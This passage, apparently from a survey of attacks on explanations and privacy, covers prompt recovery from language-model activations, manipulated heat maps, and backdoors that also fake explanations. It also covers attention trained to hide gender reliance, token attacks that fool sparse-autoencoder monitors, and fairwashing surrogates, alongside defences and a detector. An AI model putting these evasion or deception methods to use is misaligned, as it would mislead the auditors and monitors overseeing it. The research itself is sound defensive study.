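Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always produce different activations in the standard type of language model. Exceptions require specially constructed parameters, which random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of producing. The proof treats the parameters as continuous numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models. No pair had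 the same activations.

Their recovery method, SIPIT, relies on the fact that these models read from left to right. The activations for the third word, for example, depend only on the first three words. An attacker who has the model's weights and the activations at one layer proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on candidate first tokens until the activations match the stolen ones.
2. Keep that token, and try candidates for the second token in the same way.
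3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

Trying every token would be slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first. It recovered each of 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average to recover, compared with over an hour when the researchers tried tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

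SIPIT needs the activations for every token. The last token's activations are enough to identify the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't have an efficient way to recover it from those alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method that recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. The attacker can also check the result without seeing the original prompt, because the recomputed activations stop matching the stolen ones after a wrong token.

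*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on longer prompts and included a safety auditor among the possible attackers. An auditor with permission to study activations for signs of errors or misuse could secretly store them and reconstruct what users wrote. From the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt, with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100.

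That attack used the model's weights, but an auditor without them can train a separate model to translate activations into text, using activations from prompts the auditor wrote or collected. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a translator trained on general prompts scored 90.8 on mental health questions but 60.4 on programming problems, which were less like its training data.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits activations is handling the user's text and should have the same data-protection duties. The experiments support this for full activations, but they do not show whether a prompt could also be recovered from a short list of active sparse autoencoder features, which contains far less information.

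### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the strongest general protection for training records. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε give a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. The provider usually limits how much each record can influence training and adds random noise.

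If δ is zero and ε is 1, including someone's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can therefore catch at most 2.72% of members, so the 5.13% result on the home equity loans would be impossible. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, and the guarantee no longer rules out catching every member at that false-positive rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on members and non-members, can't exceed ½ + (1 − e^(−ε))/2, which is 54.8% when ε is 0.1.

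An explanation computed only from a private model has the same guarantee, because further calculation can't recover information that the noise has hidden. But many explanation methods also use reference records, such as the average borrower's data in the loan example. Oksuz and colleagues note that these records need separate protection if they are private.

Private training does not protect the refused applicant, because its guarantee compares two training datasets, and the applicant's record is in neither. Suppose private training changes the lender's weights to (0.48, 0.33, −0.75). The applicant's letter would then give the shares as (−0.48, −0.99, −0.75). A thief who learns the new weights from two invented applications recovers the same income, years and debt as before, because the formula works for any nonzero weights.

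The lender could add noise to the letter itself, but to blur the applicant's income by about £10,000, it would need to add noise of about 0.5 to the income share, which is as large as the share itself. The applicant might then read that a low income had counted in favour of the loan.

Private training can also make the model worse. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings reduced membership inference but could substantially damage predictions and explanations. Huang and colleagues report much weaker attacks and high accuracy. They started from models already trained on other images and applied differential privacy only to the final stage of training, which may explain the difference. For counterfactuals, Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training could move the decision boundary, so that some applicants would have to make larger changes to get a loan.

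### Protecting explanations and activations

A less demanding option is to alter explanations before release. In *DeepLeak* (January 2026), Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. They first built a stronger attack that used only the explanations, and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had. They then capped extreme scores, hid some scores, or added noise adjusted to each method's sensitivity. These measures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Combining the measures gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness.

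This is a good result for a provider worried about membership inference on images, but it may not hold for other attacks. Suppose the lender caps every share at 0.6 in either direction, so the applicant's letter shows (−0.5, −0.6, −0.6). The thief still recovers the income exactly, and learns that the applicant has been in the job for at most three years and owes at least £37,500.

Protecting only the predictions fails more clearly. The defence MemGuard slightly changes a model's confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, but leaves the explanations alone. Liu and colleagues used four kinds of explanation to attack a model protected by MemGuard and still reached AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885. Altering only the explanations doesn't stop an attack that uses only predictions either, so a provider has to test all its outputs together.

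Protecting activations is harder still, because the later layers of the model need the same information that the attacker wants. Dong and colleagues tried several defences against their translation attack:

- Storing the model's weights with less precision hardly affected the attack.
- Adding noise to the model's input cut its score on a test of general knowledge below 40% before it did much to stop the attack.
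- Randomly deleting 70% or more of the activations reduced the model to guessing, yet the recovered text still resembled the original.
- Adding differentially private noise to the activations, which does aim to protect the prompt, left the attack equally effective at ε = 5,000. That value is far too large to guarantee anything, and the model had already lost some accuracy. Much smaller values made the model almost useless.

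Dong and colleagues recommend secure hardware that hides the computation from whoever runs the server. An auditor who needs to examine activations could run the analysis inside such hardware and take away only the findings, or use test prompts that contain no personal data.

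## Altering heat maps and other explanations of neural networks

An attacker can change a model's explanation without changing its answer. An outsider does this by slightly altering one input, while a provider can do it for every input at once by altering the model's weights.

### Changing the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the outsider's attack as an optimisation problem. For an image x and an explanation method I, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

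maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

D measures how much two explanations differ, and ε again limits how far each pixel can change. The attacker works out how each pixel affects D, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it, and trims any change larger than ε. After 300 steps, the attacker keeps the most effective image that still receives the original label. Depending on the choice of D, the attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, shifts the map's centre, or concentrates the map on a chosen region. In one example, the network still recognised a lorry, but the heat map highlighted a cloud above it.

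Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 classes. The network's labels never changed, and its confidence hardly did. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference image to the real one, was the hardest of the three main methods to manipulate. The team also attacked explanations that list the most influential training images. In a test on roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the top five training images stayed there after the attack.

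Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gained much finer control. Their attacker picks a complete target map hᵗ and minimises:

L = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, h is the explanation and g is the network's output. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, the second keeps all the class scores nearly unchanged, and γ sets the balance between them. For example, altering a photograph of a dog can give it the heat map of a cat photograph. Another altered image produced a heat map containing the text "this explanation was manipulated".

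The attack was tested on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The network assigned every altered image to the same class as before, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001, but the heat maps closely resembled the attack's target maps. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

However, the attacker needs the network's weights to compute these steps. Noppel tested images optimised against one network on other networks with the same design and training data. Their explanations on those networks were about as far from the target as those of unaltered images. A copy obtained by model extraction might therefore not be good enough, since it can match the original's answers without matching its gradients. Baniecki and Biecek list two newer attacks that search by trial and error and don't need the weights.

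### How a gradient can turn while the output stays still

Suppose a lender measures risk by the larger of two debts, x₁ on credit cards and x₂ on a car, in tens of thousands of pounds:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The second form is a small neural network with one rectified linear unit (ReLU). Two applicants with almost the same debts have the same risk but completely different gradients:

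| | Card debt | Car debt | Risk | Gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0.502, 0.498) |
| Applicant B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0.498, 0.502) |

Moving £100 from one debt to the other switches the explanation from "only the cards matter" to "only the car matters". On a graph, the points with a risk of 1.00 form two straight lines that meet in a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to these lines, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. A large ReLU network has many corners, and an image has thousands of pixels that an attacker can change to reach one.

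Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and q be two inputs with the same output. Under mild conditions:

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

The distance d(p, q) is measured along the surface of equal output, and λ is the largest curvature of that surface nearby. Between the two applicants, the gradient changes by √2 ≈ 1.41 over a path of length 0.02, so a smooth surface would need a curvature of at least about 71 somewhere on that path. At a true corner, the curvature is infinite. A linear model has zero curvature, so this attack can't change the gradient of the original loan model.

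### Ordinary instability

Sharp corners also make explanations change even without an attack. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise of up to 8 brightness levels to each pixel. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

Heat maps can still be useful, because the random noise left their overall shape largely intact. A reader can put more trust in "the network used the dog's head" than in a ranking of individual pixels. A coherent map in the wrong place may be a sign of a deliberate attack, since random noise scatters the important pixels.

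Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation must stay roughly constant near an input to be valid there. But the model's own behavior may vary near that input. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after their attack. The gradients for applicants A and B are also both correct, but neither describes how the lender judges people with similar debts.

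Stability is also easy to fake. A heat map that highlights the border of every image is perfectly stable but contains no information about the prediction.

### Smoothing explanations and training sturdier networks

Dombrowski and colleagues defend against altered images by rounding off the corners. While computing the explanation, they replace each ReLU with a smooth function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

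A large β gives almost the original ReLU, and a β of about 1 works well in practice. With β = 1, the gradient turns by only about half a degree between the two applicants in the table above. The predictions don't change, because the network still uses its ordinary ReLUs for those. In the paper's experiments, smoothing a manipulated image's explanation restored the original map. An auditor could therefore treat a large disagreement between the raw and smoothed maps as a warning sign.

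SmoothGrad gives similar protection but takes 10 to 50 times as much computation because it averages many maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to alter the smoothed map instead, but with considerably less success.

The drawback is that a smoothed gradient describes a slightly different model. For an applicant who owes £30,000 on cards and £10,000 on a car, a small change in the car loan does not affect the risk, but the smoothed gradient, (0.88, 0.12), gives the car loan 12% of the weight.

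Developers can instead train the network to have less curvature. Baniecki and Biecek describe a method from Dombrowski's group that penalises the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Other methods directly penalise differences between the explanations of neighbouring inputs. One study found that strengthening this protection takes more computation.

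Adversarial training goes further. Developers attack their own network during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Noppel extended this to explanations by also penalising any change in the Grad-CAM map, and compared nine training methods:

| Methods | What the training corrects | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, TRADES, MART | Answers on attacked images | 91–96 seconds |
| CRC | Differences between the gradients of original and randomly altered images | 120 seconds |
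| X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART, RAR | Answers and explanations on attacked images | 589–612 seconds |
| ATEX | Outputs on images altered along the gradient and at right angles to it | 757 seconds |

Most of the adversarial training methods could resist attacks on both the answer and the explanation, including the three that ignore explanations. For Grad-CAM, ordinary adversarial training therefore seems preferable because it takes about a sixth of the time, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Noppel's extended versions treat the original network's maps as correct, so they preserve any mistakes in them.

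### Changing the weights

A dishonest provider can skip all these protections and train the network to produce false maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, started with finished image classifiers and trained them further to minimise:

L = L_C + λ · L_F

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the answers correct. L_F measures how far the explanations are from what the provider wants, and λ sets how much that matters. Heo and colleagues tried three versions of L_F that hide the real evidence. They measured success on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used in the training. These are the results for Grad-CAM, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

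| Aim of the manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always highlight the edge of the image | 89.2% (0.9) | 97.3% (1.9) | 81.8% (0.7) |
| Lower the scores of the most important pixels | 96.0% (0.3) | 99.9% (1.4) | 98.3% (1.3) |
| Move the centre of the map | 81.0% (1.8) | 67.3% (1.4) | 72.7% (2.0) |

Heo and colleagues chose their own thresholds for success, so the percentages are only a rough guide. A fourth version swaps the explanations of two classes. On test images that combine elephants and fire engines, the explanation for "elephant" is meant to highlight the fire engine and vice versa. The swap worked well on VGG19 and fairly well on ResNet50, but almost never on DenseNet121.

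Researchers also altered a classifier that predicts people's incomes from census data. The original explanation gave high importance to race and sex. After the manipulation, the explanation no longer showed the importance of either, and the classifier's accuracy was essentially the same.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the training had changed how the network decides, which would make the manipulated maps accurate. They altered pixels in the order of importance given by each map and measured how quickly the network's score for its answer fell. The original maps identified the important pixels equally well for the original and the manipulated network. The manipulated maps did worse than a random order.

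An auditor could run the same test without knowing the original network. This seems more promising than adding random noise to the weights, which did not expose or undo the manipulation. But a network could learn to treat partly erased images differently from real ones, and then the test would fail.

Asking for a second kind of explanation can also help. When Heo and colleagues lowered the most important Grad-CAM scores in ResNet50, they fooled Grad-CAM on 99.9% of the images but a plain gradient map on only 0.3%. A second explanation gave less protection when they manipulated layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, because this often fooled other methods too. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and producing a convincing false map lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, with an answer counted as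 correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

Adversarial training did not protect against this manipulation. Heo and colleagues manipulated a network while continuing its adversarial training. The network remained resistant to altered images but produced false heat maps.

### Directions that real data never take

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why a provider has so much freedom to alter explanations. Real images occupy a tiny part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Training determines how a network responds when one realistic image changes into another. It barely constrains the response to changes that make an image unrealistic, because the training data contain no such images. A gradient, however, includes the network's sensitivity to both kinds of change.

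Their example is a bank that decides on loans from gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. It uses the weights (0.9, 0.1), so it discriminates heavily against women, and the gradient shows this. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant:

0.4·income − tax = 0

The bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to its score without affecting a single decision. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times as much:

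| | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

The change reduced gender's share of the total weight from 90% to less than 0.1%. The two financial features now appear to determine the score, but their effects cancel out for every real person. An auditor who resubmitted a woman's application with only the gender changed would still see the score rise by 1.8.

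For neural networks, Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an input has D features, but real data vary in only d independent directions. For any target explanation t, there is another model with exactly the same outputs on real data whose gradient h satisfies:

(1/D) · Σᵢ (hᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ d/D

The entries of both explanations are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If handwritten digits with 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the average squared error between them would be at most 0.026. The provider has less room to alter an explanation when features are few and vary independently, which is why the bank had to add a redundant feature.

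The theorem shows that such a model exists, but a provider still has to find it. Anders and colleagues trained one with the same two aims that Dombrowski and colleagues had for altered images, but changed the weights instead of the pixels. Their target map showed the number 42. The false maps closely resembled the target on images not used in training, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. One manipulated network produced false maps under three gradient-based methods, so asking for a second explanation doesn't help if the provider has prepared for it.

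The same argument suggests a defence of removing the part of the explanation that points away from the data. In the bank example, this means subtracting the component along the direction (0, 0.4, −1). Both sets of weights then become (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender is again by far the most important feature.

Nobody knows the exact manifold for images, so the defender has to estimate it. For two simple datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they had to train another neural network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say estimating the manifold for ImageNet would be difficult and take a lot of computation. The projected maps were much harder to fake, even for an attacker who targeted them directly. An auditor would also need realistic data from a source other than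 the provider, who could otherwise influence the estimate.

Attacks on LIME and SHAP also exploit a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

### Backdoors that also change the explanation

The manipulations above affect every input, so anyone who knows what a normal map looks like might notice them. An explanation-aware backdoor stays inactive until the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Baniecki and Biecek describe triggers that change only the explanation, triggers that change the answer and make the explanation highlight something irrelevant, and triggers that change the answer while the explanation still looks normal.

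The last two attacks undermine the popular defence of using heat maps to detect backdoors. This defence often works on an ordinary backdoor because the heat map highlights the trigger. In Noppel's tests on CIFAR-10, areas in the top half of the Grad-CAM scale covered 95% of the trigger in ordinary backdoored networks, but practically none of it when the backdoor also controlled the explanation. Plain gradient maps were no use in either case, because they hardly highlighted even an ordinary trigger.

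This version requires control over the whole training process, so it mainly suits a dishonest provider or a contractor who trains models for others. Noppel also built a version that requires only some poisoned training data, but the attacker must then adjust each image with full knowledge of the network. Baniecki and Biecek list these backdoors among the attacks that published defences don't clearly address.

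### Attention weights and feature visualisations

Some explanations show a network's internal parts instead of estimating from outside what the model does, which can make them seem safer. The simplest example is attention weights. Many language models combine the words of a text by computing a weighted sum, Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information from word i and αᵢ is the attention on it. The weights add up to 1, so people often read them as shares of importance.

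But the sum depends on both the attention weight α and the value v. Suppose a model that sorts job applications gives the word "she" an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of −1, which lowers the score by 0.5. If the weight falls to 0.005 and the value changes to −100, the word still lowers the score by 0.5, but its low attention weight makes it seem almost unimportant.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to hide their reliance on certain words, such as gendered pronouns, by penalizing attention to them. The models paid these words little attention but still relied on them, and they lost little accuracy. In a study with human participants, the altered attention weights misled people into thinking that a gender-biased model did not use gender. Swapping the pronouns and comparing the predictions is a better test because it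 measures the effect of the words directly.

Feature visualisation explains one internal unit of an image network. The researcher starts with random noise and changes it step by step to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. If the result looks like fur, the researcher concludes that the unit detects fur. These synthetic images look very different from photographs. The method therefore depends on how the network responds to images unlike real data, and a provider can change those responses freely.

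Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks with extra circuits that treat synthetic images differently from natural ones. The networks' feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to what the units did on photographs. Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar result without adding circuits. They trained the network further so that the search for an image that strongly activates a unit would end at an image they chose.

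Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody had manipulated process visualisations very differently from natural images, so a visualisation can mislead even when the provider is honest. Looking at the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly is a sensible check, provided the auditor chooses the photographs.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers hope to monitor language models using the features that sparse autoencoders find, for example by checking whether a feature for harmful requests is active. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider could change the features by replacing or adding a single token.

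They used three open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tries many of them, and keeps the one that changes the features most. Li and colleagues then compared the sets of most active features before and after:

- When the attacker simply wanted to disrupt the features, only about 20–30% of the original set remained.
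- When the attacker wanted the features to resemble those of an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled.
- When the attacker targeted one feature, more than 60% of the selected features could be manipulated, and about 90% in tests that tried to switch a feature off.
- The attacker consistently failed to switch on the features that had been least active, probably because many of them never respond to anything.

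Li and colleagues also tested how stable the features are under ordinary rewording by having another language model replace one word with a synonym. About 66–73% of the top features remained. None of the individual features they tracked switched on or off, whereas deliberate attacks often switched them. Harmless rewording is therefore unlikely to mislead someone who monitors one well-chosen feature, but an attacker who knows the model is a serious threat. Texts crafted against one model also worked on others, though less well.

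Li and colleagues conclude that the attack changes the features without notably affecting the model's own activations, but their evidence for this is narrow. They trained simple classifiers to detect one broad fact from the activations, such as whether a request was harmful, and these missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases after the attack. But the autoencoder calculates its features from the activations alone, so the activations must have changed too. Most of the texts also had fewer than 30 tokens, so replacing one token could change the meaning. The experiment does show that a classifier on the raw activations could still detect a harmful request when the autoencoder features had changed a great deal.

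Defences are at an early stage. Li and colleagues suggest using their attacks to find unreliable features and filter them out. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens with "…" while training the autoencoder, so that it would rely less on words that often occur together. On unfamiliar kinds of text, classifiers that used the resulting features improved by 1.5 points for one model and 2.4 for another, but they still did worse than classifiers that used the raw activations. For the smaller model, masking slightly reduced the share of variation in the activations that the features captured, from 72.2% to 71.3%. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so masking may not stop an attacker who searches for the most damaging token.

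## Replacing an unfair model with a fair-looking surrogate

A provider can hide a model's unfairness without tampering with the model's explanations. It can keep using the model and publish a global surrogate that makes nearly the same decisions but treats people more equally. An auditor who reads the surrogate may then conclude that the original is fair.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced that word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagined a company facing a "suing group" of customers who complain of discrimination and demand to know how it reached its decisions. The company answers with a short list of rules that fits most of those decisions and looks harmless.

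Researchers now use the word "fairwashing" more widely. Anders and colleagues applied it to false gradient maps, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) applies it to companies that give a regulator a doctored sample of their data.

### The provider's problem

Suppose the lender that secretly penalises one neighbourhood receives 100 applications, 50 from that neighbourhood and 50 from elsewhere. It approves 20 of the residents and 30 of the others. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups, so the usual measure of unfairness is the gap between the two rates:

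unf(b) = |P(b approves | elsewhere) − P(b approves | neighbourhood)| = |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20

A gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the residents might have more debt on average. Other measures give a fairer comparison by including only people who would have repaid, or only people who would not, but an auditor rarely knows who would have repaid.

If b is the model in use and e is the surrogate, the provider wants to solve:

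minimise P(e(x) ≠ b(x)), subject to unf(e) ≤ ε

The provider minimises the share of people on whom the two models disagree, which is one minus the fidelity. The limit ε is the largest gap the provider is willing to show.

### How much fidelity a smaller gap costs

Suppose the surrogate reverses five of the lender's decisions. It refuses three people from elsewhere whom the lender approved, and approves two residents whom the lender refused. The surrogate then approves 27 people from elsewhere and 22 residents, so the gap in approval rates is 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.10. It looks half as unfair as the model and still has a fidelity of 95%.

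The general relation follows from counting. With n people in each group, reversing one decision changes one group's approval rate by 1/n, so it narrows the gap by at most 1/n. Narrowing the gap by r therefore takes at least rn reversals among 2n people:

smallest loss of fidelity = rn / 2n = r/2

The lender could remove its gap of 0.20 completely and keep a fidelity of 90%.

A surrogate can hide unfairness with even less loss of fidelity when one group is small, because narrowing the gap by r then lowers fidelity by as little as r times that group's share of the applicants. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants live in the neighbourhood, approving ten more of them narrows the gap by 0.10 and lowers fidelity by one percentage point. A high average fidelity is therefore least reassuring when the harmed group is a small minority.

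Similar arithmetic limits how accurate a fair classifier can be. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if two groups' true rates differ, there is a lower bound on the combined error across the groups for any classifier that satisfies statistical parity. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), at least one group must then have an error rate of at least half the difference. If the lender's decisions are treated as the truth, a surrogate with no gap must disagree with the lender on at least 10% of one group.

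### How LaundryML searches for rules

The r/2 relation assumes that the surrogate can reverse any decision it likes. A readable surrogate has less freedom, because each rule applies to everyone who fits it. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program called LaundryML to find out what a provider could achieve with rule lists, such as "if debt is above 4, refuse; otherwise, if income is above 3, approve; otherwise, refuse". It gives each list a score, and lower is better:

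(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K

K is the number of rules, λ sets the penalty for long lists, and β sets how much the provider cares about looking fair. In the lender's case, narrowing the gap by r raises disagreement by at least r/2. This improves the score only if βr is greater than (1 − β)r/2, so β must be above one third.

The search needs only the model's decisions:

1. Collect the model's decisions on the suing group.
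2. Find the rule list with the best score. LaundryML uses a modified version of an existing program, CORELS, which rules out whole families of lists once it can show that none of them will win.
3. Ban one of the conditions in that list, such as "debt is above 4", and search again. Do this for each condition in turn, and store the results.
4. Take the best stored list and repeat step 3 until there are enough lists. The experiments collected 50 for each setting of β and λ.
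5. Let the provider pick the most convenient one.

Aïvodji and colleagues kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the original model, a random forest, and chose the one with the highest fidelity. On the Adult census data, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the model and 0.058 for the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. On criminal records from Florida, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%.

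Reducing the gaps alone required a fidelity loss of at most 3.6% on Adult and 4.5% on the criminal records. The actual losses were 9.2% and 25.2%, so most of the disagreement probably came from approximating a random forest with a few rules. An auditor would have good reason to reject an explanation that disagrees with the model on a quarter of its decisions. The Adult result is more worrying. In a ranking of features by influence, sex was second for the original model and last for the rule list.

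LaundryML can also explain one decision at a time, using a rule list fitted to the person's nearest neighbours in the data. With β at 0.9, it found a list with no unfairness for each of 2,634 women whom the model had placed in the lower income group. This is easy to achieve, because the list has to match the model's decision only for the woman in question. A list that places everyone in the lower income group would match the decision for each of these women and treat both groups the same.

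### The same attack on more models and more people

A larger study followed two years later. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, solved the provider's problem directly for 300 values of ε. They attacked four types of model: AdaBoost, XGBoost, random forests and neural networks. As surrogates they used logistic regression, rule lists and decision trees, and they measured unfairness in four ways, including statistical parity. The table shows the gaps in approval rates, or their equivalent, for the original models. The last column gives the fidelity of logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair, under any of the four measures:

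| Data | Groups | Gap in the original models | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | People aged 30–60 and everyone else | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | African-American and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Credit card defaults | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

The credit card result means little because the models' gap was only 0.03, which left almost no unfairness to hide. On the other datasets, honest surrogates, trained without any fairness limit, had only slightly higher fidelity than fairwashed ones, so an auditor could not tell them apart by fidelity.

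An auditor might try to catch the provider by testing the surrogate on people the provider has never seen. The 2019 experiments gave this idea some support, since fidelity was slightly lower outside the suing group. In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues held back about a sixth of each dataset for this test. The surrogates did about as well on the new people, and only a fraction of the surrogates had a considerable drop in fidelity. Building such a surrogate is the same problem as training a fair classifier with the model's decisions as the labels, so a provider can use existing methods for making fairness carry over to new data.

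They also tested whether a surrogate made for one model would still fit if another model replaced it, as in a software update. On Adult, a surrogate made for a neural network had a fidelity of 95%. It matched AdaBoost on 94% of people, the random forest on 95% and XGBoost on 93%. Models trained on the same data make mostly the same decisions, so a provider can often keep using the same fair-looking surrogate after an update.

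### Measuring how much room a provider has

Since fidelity doesn't reveal fairwashing, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring how easy it would be to fairwash a given model. Their measure uses the Rashomon set, which contains all surrogates of a given type whose performance is close to the best. For each level of fidelity from 70% to 98%, they computed the range of unfairness among the surrogates that reached it. The provider has plenty of room to mislead if some of these surrogates are much fairer than the model, but fairwashing will fail if they are all about as unfair as the model.

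For logistic regression surrogates of a neural network, the range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult. The measure shows how much opportunity there is for fairwashing but cannot show whether a provider has done it.

In the lender's case, with 95% fidelity and no limit on the form of the surrogate, the five reversals could produce gaps from 0.10 to 0.30 in steps of 0.04. An auditor who sees only a surrogate with a gap of 0.10 and a stated fidelity of 95% can therefore conclude only that the lender's own gap is between 0 and 0.20.

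### Whether the errors give the surrogate away

A surrogate that hides discrimination has to be wrong about some applicants. In the example, it approves two residents whom the lender refused, and either of them could produce a refusal letter that contradicts the published rules. The lender can avoid this by using a surrogate that instead refuses five people from elsewhere whom the lender approved. This surrogate approves 25 people from elsewhere and 20 residents. The gap is still 0.10 and the fidelity still 95%, but the surrogate matches the lender's decision on every resident. The five people it gets wrong received their loans, so they have no reason to complain.

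Comparing fidelity between the groups isn't conclusive either, because surrogates made without intent to deceive also fit some groups better than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained such surrogates on four datasets and found that fidelity differed between protected groups by 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The lender's surrogate in the original example has a fidelity of 96% in the neighbourhood and 94% elsewhere, a difference too small to look suspicious.

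The direction of the errors is more revealing. If a wrongful approval counts as +1 and a wrongful refusal as −1, the surrogate's average error is +0.04 in the neighbourhood and −0.06 elsewhere, where it wrongly refuses three of 50 people. The difference is 0.10, exactly the amount by which the surrogate understates the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that these two quantities are always equal, so a provider can't hide part of the gap without creating a matching difference in average error.

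The honest surrogates had much smaller differences in error between groups. On the three datasets with two groups, the average errors differed by at most 1.9 percentage points. On law school records with five racial groups, the difference averaged up to 4.9 points across pairs of groups. A difference of ten points would therefore deserve an explanation.

### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

The first published detector works in a similar way. In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed FRAUD-Detect, which compares the surrogate's error rates in the two groups. Suppose the lender could publish either of these surrogates:

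| Surrogate | Group | Lender's approvals that it also approves | Lender's refusals that it approves | Its approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Elsewhere | 27 of 30 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 58% |
| Honest | Neighbourhood | 18 of 20 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 42% |
| Fairwashed | Elsewhere | 25 of 30 (83%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 54% |
| Fairwashed | Neighbourhood | 19 of 20 (95%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 46% |

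The detector takes the two percentages for each group together with their complements, which gives four rates per group. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

p stands for the four rates in one group and q for those in the other. D is 0 for the honest surrogate and about 0.10 for the fairwashed one. The auditor flags a surrogate if D exceeds a chosen threshold.

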